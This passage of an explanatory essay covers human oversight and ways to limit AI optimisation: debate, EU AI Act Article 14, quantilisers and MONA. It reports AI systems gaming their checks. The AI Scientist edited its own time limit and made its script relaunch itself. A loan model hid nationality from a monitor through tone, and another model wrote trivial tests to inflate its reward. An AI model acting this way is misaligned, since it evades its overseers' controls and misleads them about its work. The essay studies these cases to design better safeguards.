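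The result is encouraging but limited. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and guessing would have scored 50%. Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, with one argument for each verdict, and it did not change people's accuracy. Their participants could research the sentences online and were already right more than two thirds of the time, so they may have needed the arguments less. Debate also does not reliably allow weaker AI judges to replace human ones. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

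Combining several people's judgements worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants' verdicts and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote did almost as well. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit from voting. Individuals without help were correct on 75.1% of all the sentences, and majority votes were correct on 80.6%.

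Voting helps because people who judge separately make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Discussion can remove this advantage if people simply join the majority. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of three copies of one language model that had to reach agreement. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority, and the panels became less accurate overall.

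Giving every reviewer the same AI critique could have a similar effect. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial using a paper that its original reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who rated it using one shared AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They may have been right to agree, or they may have anchored on the critique, staying too close to its assessment. One paper and four people are too few to show which. If they anchored, their scores contain less independent information than they seem to, and averaging them will correct fewer mistakes.

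### When to overrule the system

A reviewer who can overrule an AI system has to know when to do it. Jain and colleagues' assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and replacing all its verdicts with a human majority vote would have lowered accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while people without help were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

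These figures imply that the assistant was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences and people about 82%, so a person who disagreed with it there would more often have been wrong than right. The right to overrule the assistant was valuable in this task because the researchers knew which sentences to use it on.

Adding human verdicts made with the help of evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again and the comparison was with first-round verdicts.

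This method works only if the system's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, which might not happen when it exploits a flaw in an evaluator. If all 50 attempts at a problem exploit the same flaw, they will agree with each other, and the system will look certain. Low confidence can direct reviewers to cases that are difficult for the system, but reviewers also need to check some of the cases where it appears sure.

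In some settings, a reviewer's confidence also helps indicate whether their judgement is right. Across Carro's debate and deliberation experiments, participants were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Only about 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence. In the reading task, however, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF led evaluators to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence. Carro's experiments did not train the debaters to win anyone's approval, which may be why confidence was a better guide there.

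Experts who use game programs can sometimes learn which advice to take. After playing against Diplodocus, Zijlstra began giving up home territory under attack and pushing for regions that were easier to defend, which helped Zijlstra match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. However, Zijlstra refuses to play the full German opening mainly because of a dislike of the risk.

People can also have reason to overrule a system that is better than they are at the task, if its score leaves out something they want. The physicists who banned the tokamak controller from straining the coils did this without claiming that they could control plasma better. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about their own preferences. Reviewers still have to notice that a solution conflicts with those preferences, and a solution selected for approval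 may hide the conflict.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in important areas of medicine, education, hiring and credit scoring. A system that searches for cap sets or Go moves would not normally be classed as high-risk, but a narrow system that helps diagnose patients could be.

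The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias;
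- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The experiments suggest that some of these abilities are easier to provide than others. A company can give an overseer a stop button or a way to reject a result. It is harder to make awareness of automation bias improve decisions. Jain's participants relied too much on the assistant's verdicts despite the warnings. Tools for interpreting an output can also mislead overseers. In the same study, the assistant's reasoning made its wrong verdicts more persuasive.

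Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. As the invented example showed, a second reviewer can catch most of the exploits that the first missed, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are largely independent. Two people who see the same photograph with the same AI verdict beside it may well make the same mistake.

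None of these rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also limit the oversight rules for certain products when another EU law gives at least as much protection.

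The delay leaves time to decide how to test whether oversight works. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a maximum error rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A hospital could use a checklist to confirm that its staff are trained and can override a system. In an experiment, it could mix known errors into the system's normal output, then count how many errors the staff accept and how many correct results they reject. The hospital would need to repeat the experiment from time to time, because both rates can change as staff gain experience and the system changes.

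## Limiting what a search may return

Reviewers have an easier job if fewer exploits reach them. Designers can help by changing the search, for example by removing some of its options or making it optimise less. Most of these measures also prevent some discoveries.

### Removing options in advance

The simplest measure is to remove actions or candidates before the search begins. Dharna and colleagues report that after the tokamak team's first controller strained the machine, the team removed the coils involved from the controller's set of actions and trained it again. Removing an action is stricter than penalising it, because a search may still choose a penalised action if, for example, it earns 15 points and the penalty is only 10.

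In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give two more examples. An agent that manages a data centre's workload might be allowed to choose settings only within a safe range. An agent that uses a computer might be unable to delete a file completely. They consider such limits a sensible precaution, but the limits require people to know which actions are risky, and they work best when there are few ways to reach the same outcome. An agent that can't delete a file, for example, may still be able to overwrite it with a blank one.

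The limit also has to be somewhere the search can't change it. The AI Scientist is a system of language models that proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers gave it two hours for each run. They told Dharna and colleagues that when one set of experiments took too long, it tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers found these attempts easy to spot and patch. Enforcing the time limit from a separate program that the system couldn't edit would have been safer.

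Designers lose nothing by excluding options that contain no discoveries, but they seldom know beforehand which options those are. The tokamak physicists gained a new insight from the misused coils only because nobody had excluded them before the first experiment.

### Stopping early and staying close to known behaviour

Designers can also keep every option but optimise less. As the experiments with reward models showed, true quality often rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues, so stopping early can give a better result.

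Dharna and colleagues describe an extreme case of stopping optimisation too late. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a language model for positive sentiment, as judged by a reward model. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, however it began. Once, it ended a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that a weak sentiment model classifies weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. Stopping sooner might have kept the stories varied, but the developers would have needed to know when to stop.

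Stopping a search early may lose little quality, because the benefit of searching further tends to shrink. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates that when the true quality of N answers is normally distributed, even a perfect judge would, on average, pick an answer no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is about 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many answers raises it by only about 40%.

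A third option is to penalise the system for departing from known behaviour. Developers of language models often train for the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the measure of distance introduced earlier. The best policy under this penalty gives an answer y the probability

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes a way to approximate this policy without retraining. The original model writes several answers, and a program picks one at random, with better odds for higher rewards, instead of always taking the top scorer. This may reduce reward hacking.

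How well the penalty works depends on the scale of the rewards, so it can fail when a loophole produces a huge score. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model, all other answers have equal rewards, and β is 1. If the exploit scores 10 points more than the others, the new model returns it about 2% of the time. If it scores 20 points more, that rises to 99.8%.

Replacing each raw reward with its rank, from 0 to 1, among the original model's answers prevents this. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that with these rewards, a β of 0.01 makes only the top 5% of answers more likely, and a β of 0.001 only the top 1%. The formula implies that no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however high its raw score. Another method sets a similar limit directly.

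### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that a system should choose at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Such a system, called a quantiliser, starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the quantiliser imitates people. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the top scorer.

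Taylor proved that a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result, which follows in three steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The best fraction q has a total probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each of these probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero.
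2. The quantiliser's probability for any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. (An action on the boundary of the best fraction may get less.)
3. Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up all the actions gives Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution's expected harm is 0.001, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely plans, of which 100 would cause a disaster with a harm of 1. The quantiliser chooses at random from the top 1,000. If all 100 disastrous plans are among them, it has a 10% chance of choosing one. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the chance is still 0.1%. A system that always chose the top-scoring plan would cause a disaster if one of those 100 plans ranked first.

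The bound depends on the assumptions that the trusted distribution is fairly safe, that the system can sample from it accurately, and that an action does the same harm whether the quantiliser or a person chooses it. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the first to hold, because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

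The requirement that harm is never negative matters because, if the score also omits benefits, average harm can be low even when some harms are serious, since the benefits cancel them out. The quantiliser may then select the harms without the benefits. In Carey's version of the bound, allowing an omitted benefit of up to 1 raises the largest possible expected loss in the example from 0.1 to 99.1. Carey also shows that if omitted harms have a limit but omitted benefits do not, either imitating people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

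The bound also covers only one decision. Ten decisions, each with an expected harm of up to 0.1, could have a total expected harm of 1. If harm requires two bad choices in a row, and each is 100 times as likely as before, the combination could be 10,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it also assumes that harms are independent.

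The limit on harmful actions also applies to discoveries. If people would play a brilliant Go move one time in 100,000, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 would play it at most one time in 1,000. It would never play a move that no person would play.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right rather than reaching the finish. Another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forwards rather than hopping. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts.

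In all three tasks, quantilisers achieved more of what the designer wanted than a system that maximised the flawed score. But only one quantiliser, with a q of 0.01 on the hopping task, did much better than a system that imitated all the human attempts. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines is therefore too favourable. One difficulty may have been a lack of examples, since the top 1% of the 380 human pinball games is about four games.

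### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

Some exploits take several steps, with an early step making a later one easier to get away with. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these plans because it gives early actions credit for the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

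r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval.

A step that prepares an exploit gets no extra reward unless the overseer expects that step to be useful. The system can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step helps.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of which shared the same answer. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement,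 and they think this affected what it learned.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. Changing only the nationality on the form greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but had little effect on the MONA model's.

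In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide information, but not that the penalty caused the model to do so.

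The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used published data from a neural-network version to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

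MONA's protection depends on keeping real results out of the forecast. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to pass the nationality to the fixed copy, and the exploit returned.

MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The system still benefits from making an action look good to the overseer, and reviewers may find this persuasion hard to resist.

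Limiting a search can rule out valuable discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because experts did not foresee its value. They recommend better monitoring for the systems of early 2025, and see MONA as preparation for more capable systems whose exploits people might not notice.

Forecasts are also hard to provide. The MONA result in the camera task used forecasts from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced them with predictions from simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and exploitative behaviour. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's results came from single runs. An agent that usually fails has few chances to exploit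 anything, so these results are weak evidence on whether learned forecasts are safe.

### Holding back a second evaluator

Farquhar and colleagues could tell that MONA had produced better programs because they had tests that neither method had used in training. Such tests have little effect on the search, so they prevent few discoveries, though they may wrongly reject one at the end.

A second evaluator becomes less reliable each time designers use it to choose between results. If they rerun the search until a result passes, the evaluator becomes part of the objective. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits, each independently of the others. A single exploit has a 10% chance of passing, but if every run returns an exploit, there is about a 90% chance that one will pass within 22 runs.

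The second test should also test something different from the first. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The final test shared no prompts with the data used for training or for setting the probes' thresholds. It also included kinds of prompt missing from both, such as very long ones and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). One of AlphaEvolve's designs beat the baseline probes on this test.

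This is stronger evidence than a high score on more prompts of a familiar kind. But Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. A fixed test can't show how well a solution will work against an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

### Attacking the evaluator first

Designers can look for loopholes in a score before running a search. The simplest way is to ask whether an empty program could pass, as Weimer recommends, or to have a model read the scoring code, as AlphaEvolve's critique agent does. Designers can also test the score on examples of known quality, as Arunkumar and colleagues did before training their models. They used accurate, incomplete, padded and wrong explanations for 60 cases, and found that a score based only on the final decision was no better than chance at picking the better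 of two explanations.

They also preregistered a test using a score that rewarded explanations for naming relevant features but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Training with this score again led to padding. The score reached 0.974, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692.

Widely used evaluators can have serious gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI systems, accept an incorrect patch.

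This kind of audit needs examples whose true quality is known, and it catches only the loopholes those examples reveal. Designers can widen it by running another search for bad candidates that score highly. Kramár and colleagues report early success in using AlphaEvolve to automate attacks on their probes. But the attacking search may miss the loopholes that matter if it is much weaker than the search that will later use the evaluator.

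Fixing a loophole before the search costs no discoveries unless the fix also rejects good solutions.

### Releasing results in stages

A solution can pass every test and still do harm in use. Its developers can limit the damage by starting with a short or small trial and giving someone the authority to halt the rollout before each larger trial. A new controller might run in a simulator, then on a real machine for a few seconds, then for longer.

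The evidence for this approach in narrow searches is mostly anecdotal. The request to stop using the first tokamak controller worked because the physicists knew what the coils could withstand and the team listened to them. NASA's mission carried a more standard antenna beside each evolved one, so it did not depend entirely on the new design.

Small trials can miss harms that appear only when many people use a system. In German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted pricing software, so a trial at one station in each market would probably have shown no increase. Introducing a system in stages also helps little if the damage happens faster than anyone can respond, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines.

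The main drawback of staged release is delay. It loses fewer discoveries than a ban because people can try an unfamiliar solution before deciding whether to allow it.

### The case against objectives

All these measures assume that designers have chosen an objective and need to stop it from causing trouble. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, argue that the pursuit of an ambitious objective is itself a barrier to discovery. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, set out the argument for evolutionary search:

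1. A search with an objective keeps the candidates that seem closest to the goal.
2. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it.
3. The search therefore discards those steps and gets stuck on candidates that score well but lead nowhere.
4. The more ambitious the goal, the less its score helps to find a way there.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare a search misled by its objective to a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, and getting out requires first pushing them together.

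Their alternative is novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A search that rewards two-legged robots for distance may settle on robots that fall as far forwards as possible. Novelty search also finds robots that fall over, but it eventually runs out of new ways to fall and has to find robots that stay up. In experiments with simulated robots, it solved a maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit, and its two-legged robots walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded distance. Heading for the exit in that maze leads into dead ends, but novelty search also did well on many randomly generated mazes.

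Their other main example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and building on each other's work. Users produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from pictures that looked like something else. When researchers made some of these pictures the objective, the same algorithm could not effectively reproduce them. This supports the second step of the argument, but the failure is also partly due to chance, since producing any recognisable picture is much easier than producing one chosen in advance.

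AlphaGo and FunSearch show that a fixed objective can lead to important discoveries. In an interview with Farnam Street, Stanley accepted that people can set modest objectives. Many narrow tasks have them. For example, finding a cap set a few points larger than the last record is a small step, and the score measures exactly what mathematicians want. Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search is "not a panacea".

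Results still need checking when a search has no objective. A simulated creature that shoots into the air because of a software bug is behaving in a new way, so novelty search could reward it. The maze experiments also needed a test for whether a robot had reached the exit, even though that test did not guide the search.

### Which tasks suit which approach

Farquhar and colleagues want to restrict some searches because people can't always tell whether a strategy they don't understand is a good one that nobody had found or a bad one that the reward fails to penalise. Researchers who use FunSearch and AlphaEvolve usually give the search much more freedom and rely on checking what it returns.

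This disagreement is largely about different kinds of task. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. Anyone can check whether a cap set is valid, and a failed attempt harms nobody, so restricting the search for safety would lose discoveries for no benefit. But a failed attempt on a tokamak can damage the machine, so checking afterwards may be too late.

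| Kind of task | Example | Approach that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, harmless failures | Cap sets | Free search, then a check |
| Misleading partial scores, harmless failures | Some mazes | Novelty search, then a check |
| Dangerous trials, known risky actions | Tokamak control | Fewer actions and staged release |
| One decision, incomplete score, mostly safe human examples | Choosing an investment plan | A quantiliser |
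| Early steps that affect later evaluation | Code judged by its author's own tests | MONA |

A project can also leave the search unrestricted at first and limit it later. A fusion team could let a search use every coil in a simulator, study the results, and remove the dangerous actions before training a controller for the real machine. The physicists could then learn from an unusual strategy without risking the tokamak, as long as the simulator showed the strain on the coils or someone thought to calculate it.
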